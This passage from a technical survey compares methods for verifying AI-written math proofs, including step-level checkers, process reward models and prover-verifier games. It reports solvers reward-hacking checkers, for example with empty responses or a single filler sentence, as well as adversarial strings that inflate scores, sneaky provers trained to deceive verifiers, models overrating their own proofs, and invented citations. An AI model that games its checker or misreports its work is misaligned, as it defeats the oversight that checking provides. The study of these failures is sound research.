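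Huang and colleagues tested mainly on IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 solutions that people had marked out of 7. They counted a solution as sound only if it had full marks. The rates given earlier for GPT-5-mini come from a subset of 300 solutions, and the full set gave similar results. Moving from a single check to the progressive form raised balanced F1 from 0.768 to 0.833 but lowered the share of sound solutions accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%.

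On the subset, Huang and colleagues also measured what each method costs:

| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Cost per solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini, twelve repeated checks | 0.87 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 0.52 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, twelve repeated checks | 0.77 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 0.79 | $0.005 |

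The progressive form gets most of the benefit with between a fifth and a third of the compute, because it stops checking a proof once it has rejected it. Repeating the whole check also works well, which means that much of the gain comes from having more chances to catch an error rather than from splitting up the proof.

Wang, Singh and colleagues found the same with individual steps. They had several models, or several runs of one model, list defects independently. A majority vote caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because different runs seldom flagged exactly the same ones. Accepting every flag from every run worked far better. They also tested a version in which the models or runs debate their findings under a moderator that sees only the discussion. This did better than accepting every flag for four of six groups and worse for the other two.

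Their jurors could also be runs of the same model. Three runs of gpt-oss-120B, each scoring at most about 69 alone, reached 82.3 after discussion, well above a single run of Opus 4.6 and at about a sixth of the cost. The runs evidently missed different errors, perhaps because each listed only some of the defects it could have found, and pooling can recover those. Pooling can't recover an error that every run misses, so this result is consistent with the evidence that models miss some of the same errors.

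### When the labels are wrong

If a checker rejects a proof that the experts passed, the experts may be wrong. Huang and colleagues read a sample of these apparent false rejections on IMO-GradingBench and sorted them by what the checker objected to.

| Checker | Rejections reviewed | Baseless objection | Minor slip | Real, critical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
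| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of Gemini's ten apparent false rejections identified real errors that the human markers had missed, while 18 of the small Qwen model's 20 were baseless. The same false rejection rate can therefore come mostly from the markers' oversights when the checker is strong and mostly from the checker's own mistakes when it is weak.

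If half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections were correct, as in this sample, it would have accepted about 92% of the sound solutions under the progressive scheme, rather than 85%. But the samples are small, and the team was judging objections raised by its own method. It also reviewed only proofs that the markers had passed and the checker had rejected, so it would have missed flawed proofs that both had passed and sound proofs that the markers had failed.

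Faulty labels may also limit what Hard2Verify can measure. GPT-5.4 scored no higher on it than GPT-5, which could mean that checking ability has stalled or that both models are close to the highest score the labels allow. Huang and colleagues thought the existing test sets were already unreliable for the strongest models.

Other mathematics tests have also contained errors. According to a release note cited in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 very hard problems in FrontierMath, revised 135 and removed 12. Those errors were in the problems and answers, which are easier to check than step labels.

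As well as comparing checkers with the expert labels, Huang and colleagues tested whether checking helped a model solve problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 IMO and revised them until a checker accepted them, and people marked the results. It scored 13 out of 42 with no checker, 17 with twelve repeated checks and 22 with the progressive form of checking. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only six problems and one run of each method. On one problem, both checked versions scored lower than the unchecked one.

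### Rewriting the proof before checking it

Barkallah and colleagues use a method they call block verification, which rewrites the proof as modules instead of only cutting it into pieces, then checks each module separately. On competition problems, another call to the model, the *calibrator*, then reads the objections and the original solution. It discards objections that come from the rewriting, grades the original steps again, and adds errors that the module checks missed. The whole procedure runs several times, and a step fails if any run rejects it.

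A test on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini compared block verification with a baseline in which the same model, given the original prompt, read the whole solution in one call and gave a verdict on every step. Both methods were repeated, and their rejections were pooled in the same way. After eight runs, both had found around 90% of the wrong steps, but block verification had flagged 28% fewer sound steps per solution. When results were counted by solution instead of by step, block verification found more of the flawed solutions but was not consistently more precise. It also beat the baseline on research papers.

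The team then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Result on finding wrong steps |
| --- | --- |
| Rewriting, without comparing the modules with the original | Slightly worse than the full method, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Rewriting, then one call to judge the whole rewritten proof | Better than the baseline, worse than the full method |
| Rewriting and module checks, without the calibrator's judgment | Worse than the baseline |
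| No rewriting: one call per original step, with the full solution in view | More precise, but misses many more errors |
| No rewriting: one call per original step, showing only that step and the problem | Worst of all |

The fourth row is the most direct test of whether splitting up the check helps on its own. Checking each step separately took about as many calls as checking each module, since the average solution had 9.3 steps and 9.9 modules. But it took six rounds, or about 56 calls, to find as many errors as the baseline found in one call. Giving each step its own call made the checker flag too few errors. This is evidence against the idea that a narrow question is enough to make a model harder to persuade.

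The last row is partly explained by the labels, because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake. A checker that sees one step alone can't detect these inherited errors, so it will pass many steps that are labelled wrong. The module checks have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they assume that the earlier modules are correct. This may be one reason the method does so badly without the calibrator, which can see the whole solution and mark inherited errors.

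The second and third rows also suggest that the module checks are most useful for pointing out possible errors to a model that reads the whole solution. The rewriting helps even when a single call judges the result, but the raw objections from the module checks are too unreliable to use directly. The full method therefore succeeds partly because a model reads the whole solution, the approach that step-level verification was meant to replace.

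Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, give another reason why single steps are hard to check. Ordinary prose doesn't show which earlier statements a step depends on, and a model that has to infer them will often leave some out. They choose the size of the piece to check separately from the amount of context to provide. For tightly structured arithmetic, they check single statements. For the looser solutions in ProcessBench, they check one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs in view, and stop at the first failure. They report that matching the size of the piece to the style of the text works better than either judging the whole solution at once or splitting it more finely.

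### Proofs that look complete

Competition markers usually award partial credit, and a language model that does the same can give credit to a proof that only looks right. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. They then compared many ways of having a language model score the proofs on the same scale.

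Without any guidance on the problem, every model tested scored proofs too high, mainly the bad ones. OpenAI's o3 gave 0.9 points too many on average, and GPT-4o gave 2.6. When o3 had a reference solution and a marking scheme, its average bias almost disappeared.

Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median score from five o3 runs given both documents. Its scores differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. When it chose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62, and using a model that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

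This agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the experts and o3 used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme, its scores differed more from the experts'.

They also examined 50 proofs on which ProofGrader was often at least two points off. Some of the proofs it scored too high had false central claims but followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated machinery such as custom transformations. It also mistook some fatal errors for small gaps in justification. A marking scheme lists the steps of a good proof, and a solver can state every step without proving any of them. But ProofGrader gave too few points about as often as too many, sometimes because it deducted points twice for the same flaw or demanded trivial details.

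*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a checker used to decide whether solutions were complete. The researchers read 17 solutions on which the checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The checker was wrong about 13, including 10 it had accepted even though an important step was missing. Most of those 10 used a technique that could have led to a proof if completed, so the checker was apparently giving credit for a promising approach rather than a valid argument.

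### Where the error began

A checker can correctly reject a flawed proof but misidentify the first wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts this as a separate kind of failure, alongside missed errors and false rejections. It is common even in strong models. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was the first wrong one in only about 68%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91% and 51%.

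In the n = 15 proof, for example, a checker that overlooks the missing condition in step 3 may still reject a fourth step concluding that 15 divides 3 or 5, because that is plainly false. The checker has then detected the error but placed it one step too late.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to correct for this by checking each step in two directions. The first check is the usual one, whether the problem and the earlier steps support the step. The second is whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, their method breaks that part of the argument into smaller pieces and checks again. A model then compares the most likely sources of the error, partly by testing rewritten versions of them. They report that the method locates errors better than existing checkers in mathematical,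 medical and structured reasoning.

They also prove that looking only at earlier steps can't always reveal the earliest sign of trouble. This follows almost directly from their definitions, which count a bad connection to the next step as such a sign. A perfect step-level verifier would not need the second check, since it would reject the first invalid step when it reached it. The second check is useful because real verifiers miss errors, and a later contradiction gives them another chance to notice.

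The first error may also not be the one that matters. Kong and colleagues had their experts read every proof to the end, because model-written proofs often contain a minor error before the one that invalidates them. A checker that stops at the first problem may report a typo and never reach the fatal step. One of the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes an instruction to stop at the first problem. Stopping there is enough to decide whether a proof is perfect, but it gives poor guidance to someone who has to repair it.

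Describing an error helps a model repair its solution more than only marking where the error is. Wang, Singh and colleagues had the model Nemotron 3 Super solve 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, 64 times each. Their jury flagged 877 of the 1,920 solutions, of which 57.6% had the right final answer. The solver then tried those problems again. It got 71.2% right when given only the steps the jury had flagged, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. Some of the improvement over 57.6% probably came from the second attempt, but the solver had one in both cases, so the five extra points came from the explanations.

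## Training checkers, and solvers that learn to satisfy them

In most of the tests so far, the checker had no influence on the solver's solutions. In practice, developers often train a model to check steps, then use its verdicts to pick the best of many solutions or to reward the solver during training. The checker then influences which solutions it has to check, so its error rates on ordinary solutions may no longer apply.

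### Rewarding answers or steps

A model can learn from whether its final answers are right (*outcome supervision*) or from feedback on its steps (*process supervision*). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on school-level word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). One version of their solver learned from final answers alone, and another from full solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a *reward model*, a model trained to score solutions, picked one. Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with right answers.

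| What the solver learned from | How one solution was picked | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
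| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of supervision led to similar rates of wrong answers, but the solver that learned from answers alone was much more likely to reach a right answer through a wrong step. The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if it counted only solutions in which both annotators found an error, and 22.8% if it counted those in which at least one did.

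The predictions of the reward model trained on answer labels matched the human step labels more closely than they matched the answer labels. This may be because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their problems.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder competition problems and collected far more step labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly despite wrong answers, since the PRM must have missed an error in each one. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

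The process reward model in "Let's Verify Step by Step", trained on labels for individual steps, picked a right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it picked the right answer from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on whether final answers were correct and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, and the model trained on step labels again did better. They suggest that Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer accuracy between the two kinds of training because they had far fewer step labels.

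This is good evidence that step labels help a checker select correct answers. It doesn't show that the selected solutions had sound steps, because Lightman and colleagues graded only the answers. They also never trained the solver to raise the PRM's scores.

The labels in both studies measured more than validity. Lightman and colleagues labeled a correct step positive only if it also made progress, and neutral otherwise. Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked a step wrong if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution, even if the step was true.

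### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labelled steps automatically by sampling continuations, the method that Zhang and colleagues later found worse for locating errors. Training Mistral-7B against the resulting step scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Also using the scores to choose among the trained model's answers raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%.

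Such labels reflect a step's promise, and taking more samples doesn't turn them into a test of validity. Let p be the chance that a continuation from some step reaches the right answer. If one success out of k continuations is enough to label the step correct, it gets that label with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a step is labelled correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. If the solver recovers from an invalid step 10% of the time, that step is labelled correct 57% of the time with eight continuations. A valid step in a hard problem, from which only 5% of continuations succeed, is labelled wrong 66% of the time. Sampling 32 continuations reduces the chance of labelling the valid step wrong to 19%, but increases the chance of labelling the invalid step correct to 97%.

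The method also needs a known final answer, so it cannot label open-ended proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes step labels from the proof assistant Lean and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language.

### Writing a critique before the verdict

The PRMs described so far return only numbers. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained one called ThinkPRM to reason in writing about each step before judging it. In one example, one step of a solution is the claim that cutting a unit cube from a corner of a 4 by 2 by 2 block doesn't change its surface area. ThinkPRM checks this, works out that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, and accepts the step.

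To make ThinkPRM's training data, the team had an existing model critique solutions from Lightman and colleagues' collection. They kept 1,000 critiques that were reasonably short and whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These covered about 8,000 labelled steps, roughly 1% of the collection. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM still beat a score-only PRM trained on the whole collection by up to 8 points. It was also better at selecting answers to science questions (by 8%) and programming problems (by 4.5%), although its training data was all mathematics.

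Training a model to check steps also worked better than asking the same model to do it untrained. Untrained models often tried to solve the problem themselves, or repeated themselves until they ran out of space without giving a verdict. Some of the improvement therefore comes from finishing the task in the required format. When both could write the same amount of text, ThinkPRM beat the untrained checker by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench.

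Khalifa and colleagues filtered critiques only by whether their verdicts matched human labels, and they acknowledge that some of the critiques they kept may be spurious. ThinkPRM could therefore have learned from critiques that correctly rejected a step but gave an incorrect reason.

### Right answers from unsound solutions

Uesato and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind right answers on school problems. This is much more common on harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had graduate students mark solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had been rewarded for right answers during training. On 146 competition problems with a definite answer, the models got 117 right (80.1%), but only 58 solutions (39.7%) had sound reasoning throughout. On the IMO problems, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, and none of those 13 solutions was sound.

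Most of the flawed solutions contained a logical fallacy (60%) or a guess (34%), such as generalising from a few examples. A lucky guess gets full credit when only the final answer is marked, so training on answers does nothing to discourage guessing. But Guo and colleagues did not mark solutions from comparable models trained differently, so they don't show how much of the problem the training caused.

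They also compared a holistic judge with a checker that checks each step in a separate call and rejects the solution if any step fails. They ran both with and without a list of common errors, such as guessing and circular reasoning. The table shows F1, which here combines the share of flawed solutions caught with the share of rejections that were correct.

| Model | Holistic | Step by step | Holistic, with error list | Step by step, with error list |
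| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Checking step by step helped in seven of the eight comparisons, by about 5 points on average. The error list helped in all eight, by about 10 points, but it came from the categories used to mark this dataset and may suit it unusually well. Barkallah and colleagues had less favourable results for separate calls, which missed many errors, but they used a stronger baseline, a single call that gave a verdict on every step.

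### What changes under optimisation

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of sound solutions and 5% of flawed ones. The solver gets 80% of its attempts right on half of the problems and never solves the other half. If it makes one attempt at each problem, about 8% of the accepted solutions are flawed. If it makes up to 20 independent attempts and stops when the checker accepts one, about 40% are flawed. The checker's error rates haven't changed, but the solver now has up to 20 chances to get a flawed solution accepted on each problem it can't solve.

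Training can make this worse, because the solver learns which kinds of solution the checker accepts and produces more of them, which is called *reward hacking*. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models (PRMs) are vulnerable to reward hacking because they predict whether a step is right, whereas a program can check some properties exactly.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) measured how two open PRMs respond to style and logic, first without any optimisation. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, and Skywork's estimates the chance of eventual success. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

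| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Unjustified assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |

On ordinary solutions, style hardly affected the scores and logic affected them a good deal, though Skywork's PRM was weak at detecting an added assumption. The team next searched for 100-token strings (tokens are words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the best string raised a small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. It typically contained connectives such as "therefore" and formatting marks. A larger Skywork PRM's average score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly.

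Qwen's PRM resisted that attack, but a solver trained against it still learned to exploit it. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on AIME problems using reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The PRM's score was the only reward. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the solver had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

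That sentence contains no error, so a checker that looks only for invalid steps is right to pass it. The mistake was to reward the absence of errors without requiring the argument to reach a conclusion.

With Skywork's small PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the team rephrased the trained solver's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score on these problems was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain depended on wording. The low accuracy suggests that the other 57% did not reflect correct mathematics either. The solver was very weak for these problems, so it had little chance of earning rewards with correct solutions.

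*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports similar behaviour from a larger solver, which learned to give empty or nonsensical responses that a PRM rated highly. In another run these disappeared, but the solver began to write its whole solution as one long step. With only one step to check, a step-level verifier judges the solution as a whole. Anyone who trains a solver this way therefore needs to control how it divides its solution into steps.

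### Training a checker against a deceptive solver

One response is to train the checker on the arguments that fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school-level word problems. Their verifier judged each solution as a whole and was usually much smaller than the solver. The solver earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated highly, provided the answer was right in its *helpful* role and wrong in its *sneaky* role. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on solutions from all rounds so far, using the known answers to label them right or wrong.

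The aim was to train a verifier that accepts the helpful solver's right solutions and rejects every wrong one that a similar solver could write. In practice, sneaky solvers needed more and more training to find a weakness. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the solver's computing power resisted every attack the team tried, each of which lasted up to 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a tenth the size of these remained exploitable for several more rounds. A verifier as large as the solver did not become more robust, possibly because the solver could predict its mistakes more easily.

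The flaws that still fooled the checker became subtler. GPT-4 rated the sneaky solutions piece by piece, and over the rounds the average piece improved while the worst one stayed bad. In a late example, the solution translated the problem's words into the wrong equation. Having the flaw concentrated in one place should help a step-level verifier, but misread problems are among the errors such verifiers handle worst.

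Over the training rounds, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful solver's work. They became worse at judging the sneaky solver's work, though Kirchner and colleagues say that part of the study had design flaws. When the team instead trained a solver only for right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, but it was more accurate than the helpful solver.

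### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a checker for full proofs, where there may be no final answer to compare. It reads the whole proof, describes any problems, and gives a score s′ of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts scored an initial set of proofs written by a model. During training, the verifier's reward was

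1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score, provided that it used the required format.

This formula has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To close it, the team had experts rate the verifier's critiques and used those ratings to train a second checker, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by an invented flaw no longer earned full reward.

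The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier gave both ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the improvement may be partly another case of a model learning to satisfy its checker.

The solver needed a similar correction. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore based 0.76 of the solver's reward on the proof's score and 0.24 on the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment. A solver that writes a worthless proof and rates it worthless can earn 0.24, while one that rates the same proof perfect earns nothing. The solver can earn the full 1 only if the verifier also rates the proof perfect.

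As the solver improved, its errors became harder for people to label, so the team automated the labelling:

1. The verifier checks a proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every critique that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the critique is valid.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique survives review, the proof counts as fully correct. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded.

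This amounts to pessimistic aggregation with a filter for false alarms. It replaced human labellers entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every run misses the same error in step 4, the flawed proof enters the training data as a perfect one, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

For the hardest problems, the solver started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts who marked the final proofs judged five of the six 2025 IMO problems solved and gave the system 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. This is the clearest evidence here that a solver can train against a learned checker and produce better proofs as judged by people. The checker judged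 each proof as a whole, so a checker doesn't seem to need separate verdicts on every step to remain useful when a solver trains against it.

### The Cognitive Well

A solver can also adapt to a checker without training. In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a system in which a model writes a proof, a grader lists its flaws, and the solver revises it until the grader accepts it five times in a row. The makers of IMO-ProofBench, a test of olympiad proofs, ran the system on their 30 hardest problems. The system's own grader accepted proofs for 28 of them, but most of those proofs were completely wrong.

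*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to describe the trap in its title, the "cognitive well". The solver revises its proof each time to answer the grader's objections. If the grader misses a flaw, the solver may keep revising a wrong proof until the grader has no objections left.

They traced at least some of the false acceptances to a loophole in the grader's instructions. One proof admitted that it was incomplete and claimed only two partial results. The grader checked those results and often stopped there, accepting the proof in 6 of 20 new checks. When the team deleted the admission, the grader accepted the proof in none of 20 checks. At a 30% acceptance rate, five acceptances in a row would happen about once in 400 tries, but a system that keeps revising and rechecking gets many tries. A step-level verifier could make the same mistake if nobody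 asks it whether the last step proves the original claim.

It is less clear how often the problem occurs. In Dang and colleagues' own run of the system, it solved 14 problems, gave up on 15 and returned only one false success, although the automatic grader they used can miss errors.

Their remedy takes the doubtful part of a proof out of its surroundings:

1. Four solvers attempt the problem, and a strict grader lists the gaps. The system accepts a proof that gets full marks in three separate gradings.
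2. Otherwise, a model picks out a few claims on which the best attempts depend and writes each one, and its negation, as a problem that makes sense on its own.
3. New solvers, which see neither the original problem nor the failed proofs, try to prove the claim and to prove its negation.
4. If exactly one of the two proofs passes the grader, the system stores the result and gives it to the next group of solvers. One solver in that group starts afresh, so that the system doesn't get stuck on one idea.

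In the n = 15 proof, the doubtful claim is that whenever n divides a product, it divides one of the factors. A reader may miss the error in the middle of a fluent proof, but someone trying to prove the claim false only needs to notice that 15 divides 3 × 5 and neither 3 nor 5. Trying to prove both the claim and its negation also exposes some of the grader's mistakes. The two can't both be true, so if the grader accepts both proofs, the system treats the question as unresolved.

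The table compares scores on the 30 problems with estimated costs.

| System | Score | Cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and Yang's system, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | about $370 |
| Dang and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | about $41 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 61.9% | up to about $3,000 |
| Dang and colleagues, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | about $9 |

Some of these scores come from experts and others from an automatic grader, but the two agreed well on the runs that Dang and colleagues graded both ways. The method also worked with other models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.8% with a single call and 85.7% with the full system.

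Part of that improvement comes from making more attempts. To separate this from the effect of the extracted claims, the team removed steps 2 to 4 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro use the same amount of compute for ordinary solving and grading. It scored 34.3%, compared with 55% for the full system. Scores across ten runs with a cheaper model had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a gap of 21 points is unlikely to be chance.

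The evidence that the benefit comes from removing the context is much weaker. Dang and colleagues had the system try to settle 73 extracted claims, first in isolation and then with the original problem and two earlier attempts included. It settled 30 in isolation and 25 with the context. They emphasise that 20 of the 30 failed with the context, but 15 others must have succeeded only with it, and a split of 20 to 15 could easily be chance. The benefit may come mostly from stating the claim precisely and trying to disprove it.

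They also found that the grader whose marks best match people's isn't necessarily the best one to use in such a system. Their strict grader accepted 17% of the solutions that people had marked 5 or lower out of 7, and rejected 26% of those marked 6 or 7. When they also gave it earlier attempts at the same problem, its marks matched people's far more often, but it accepted 27% of the poor solutions and rejected only 9% of the good ones. The full system worked better with the strict grader. A false rejection leads to another round of solving, while a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof.

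## Checking research mathematics

Unlike a competition proof, which rests on results that every marker knows, a research proof may cite a theorem that only a few specialists have read and leave out assumptions that everyone in the field makes. So when a step-level verifier finds a premise missing, the argument may be wrong, but the premise may also be in a paper that the verifier hasn't seen or be something that specialists leave unstated.

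### What referees found in AI-written proofs

Much of the evidence comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the first ten questions in February 2026 for anyone to try. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's own test of four AI systems on ten new problems, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had at least two referees. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

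The referees often found that a solution gave great detail on the routine parts and too little on the hardest step. Sometimes the only support for a key claim was a mention of "standard arguments" that were never given, or a citation to a paper that doesn't contain the claim. In 12 of the 39 solutions, the referees found a citation that was wrong, invented, or didn't support the claim.

On one probability problem, two systems built their proofs on a similar pair of lemmas, which they attributed to the literature, but the referees found neither lemma in the cited sources. The referees constructed a counterexample to the main lemma in one proof. In the other, even a slightly weaker version of the main lemma is a form of an open conjecture. The rest of the second proof looked correct, so a verifier that accepted the citations would have found little to object to.

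Solvers have improved since then. First Proof (2026) reported in October that the best system had solved nine of ten new problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. But a missing citation doesn't make a step invalid, and the referees for First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scored attribution separately from correctness.

### Expanding each step

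Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, used proofs from First Proof to test a verifier that must fill in the details of a step before accepting it. The model has to write a longer derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route, rather than simply look for errors. If it can't write one, the step is suspect.

The expansion sorts everything that the step uses into three lists:

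- Γ, the *local context*, contains statements from the proof that still apply at that point.
- Σ, the *global knowledge*, contains nontrivial results from outside the proof.
- T, the *background theory*, contains routine rules such as algebra and basic logic.

The step is valid if the statements in Γ and Σ are true and imply its conclusion a by the rules in T:

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a.

Sun's example is the usual proof that √2 is irrational. One step infers that an integer a is even because a² is even. Γ contains "a² is even" and "a is an integer", which the text leaves implicit. Σ contains the theorem that an integer with an even square is even. T is empty because the conclusion follows directly. In the n = 15 proof, "n is prime" would be missing from Γ at step 3.

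The verifier is an agent, a model that works through a task over many rounds and can search the web. It proceeds as follows:

1. Every step starts as *open*. The agent expands the most critical open step, and splits it if it contains more than one inference.
2. A step becomes *verified* once its expansion is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source, with a note on why it applies. The agent may not replace the author's argument with a different one.
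3. A step becomes *flawed* only if the agent can exhibit the flaw, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem used outside its conditions. Failing to prove a difficult step is not enough.
4. The agent re-examines each flaw it reports. If the objection turns out to concern only wording or an unstated convention, the step becomes open again.
5. The agent accepts the proof when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if a flaw survives re-examination, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

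A rejection can therefore mean either that the agent found an error or that it ran out of approaches to try. The difference matters because only a reported error gives the reader something specific to confirm.

### Results on 21 proofs

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written answers to First Proof's first ten questions. Experts had judged 11 of them sound and 10 flawed. Nine of the sound proofs came from Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. Rejecting a flawed proof counted as a success only if the checker also pointed to a faulty step. All the methods used GPT-5.4, some through OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The table gives averages over three runs.

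| Method | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct (of 21) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holistic judge | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Holistic judge in Codex, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Sentence by sentence, with plain comments | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent caught all ten flawed proofs, while the holistic judges caught about eight. But the sentence-by-sentence version judged just as many proofs correctly overall as the agent did. It re-examined flaws using the same procedure, and differed from the agent mainly in writing an ordinary comment on each step instead of filling in the three lists.

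Sun calls the constraints on premises and sources "indispensable". *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, a conference version, says the comparison "suggests" this. The table doesn't support either claim, because with the constraints the method caught one more flawed proof but also wrongly rejected one more correct proof. Working through the proof in steps may well have helped, but both step-by-step methods also returned to unresolved steps over several rounds, so some of their advantage over the holistic judges could come from the extra computation.

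The flawed proof that only the agent caught was one of Aletheia's two answers to question 7, which is about topology. The proof takes a counting rule that holds for finite spaces and wrongly applies it to infinite ones. Sun cut the proof down to this argument and ran the agent on it ten more times. The agent accepted the shortened proof once and withheld approval the other nine times.

The agent was right to call the step flawed, but its reason was poor, as Sun acknowledges. It objected that the claim contradicted earlier statements, but the step is part of a proof by contradiction, where the author is trying to reach a contradiction.

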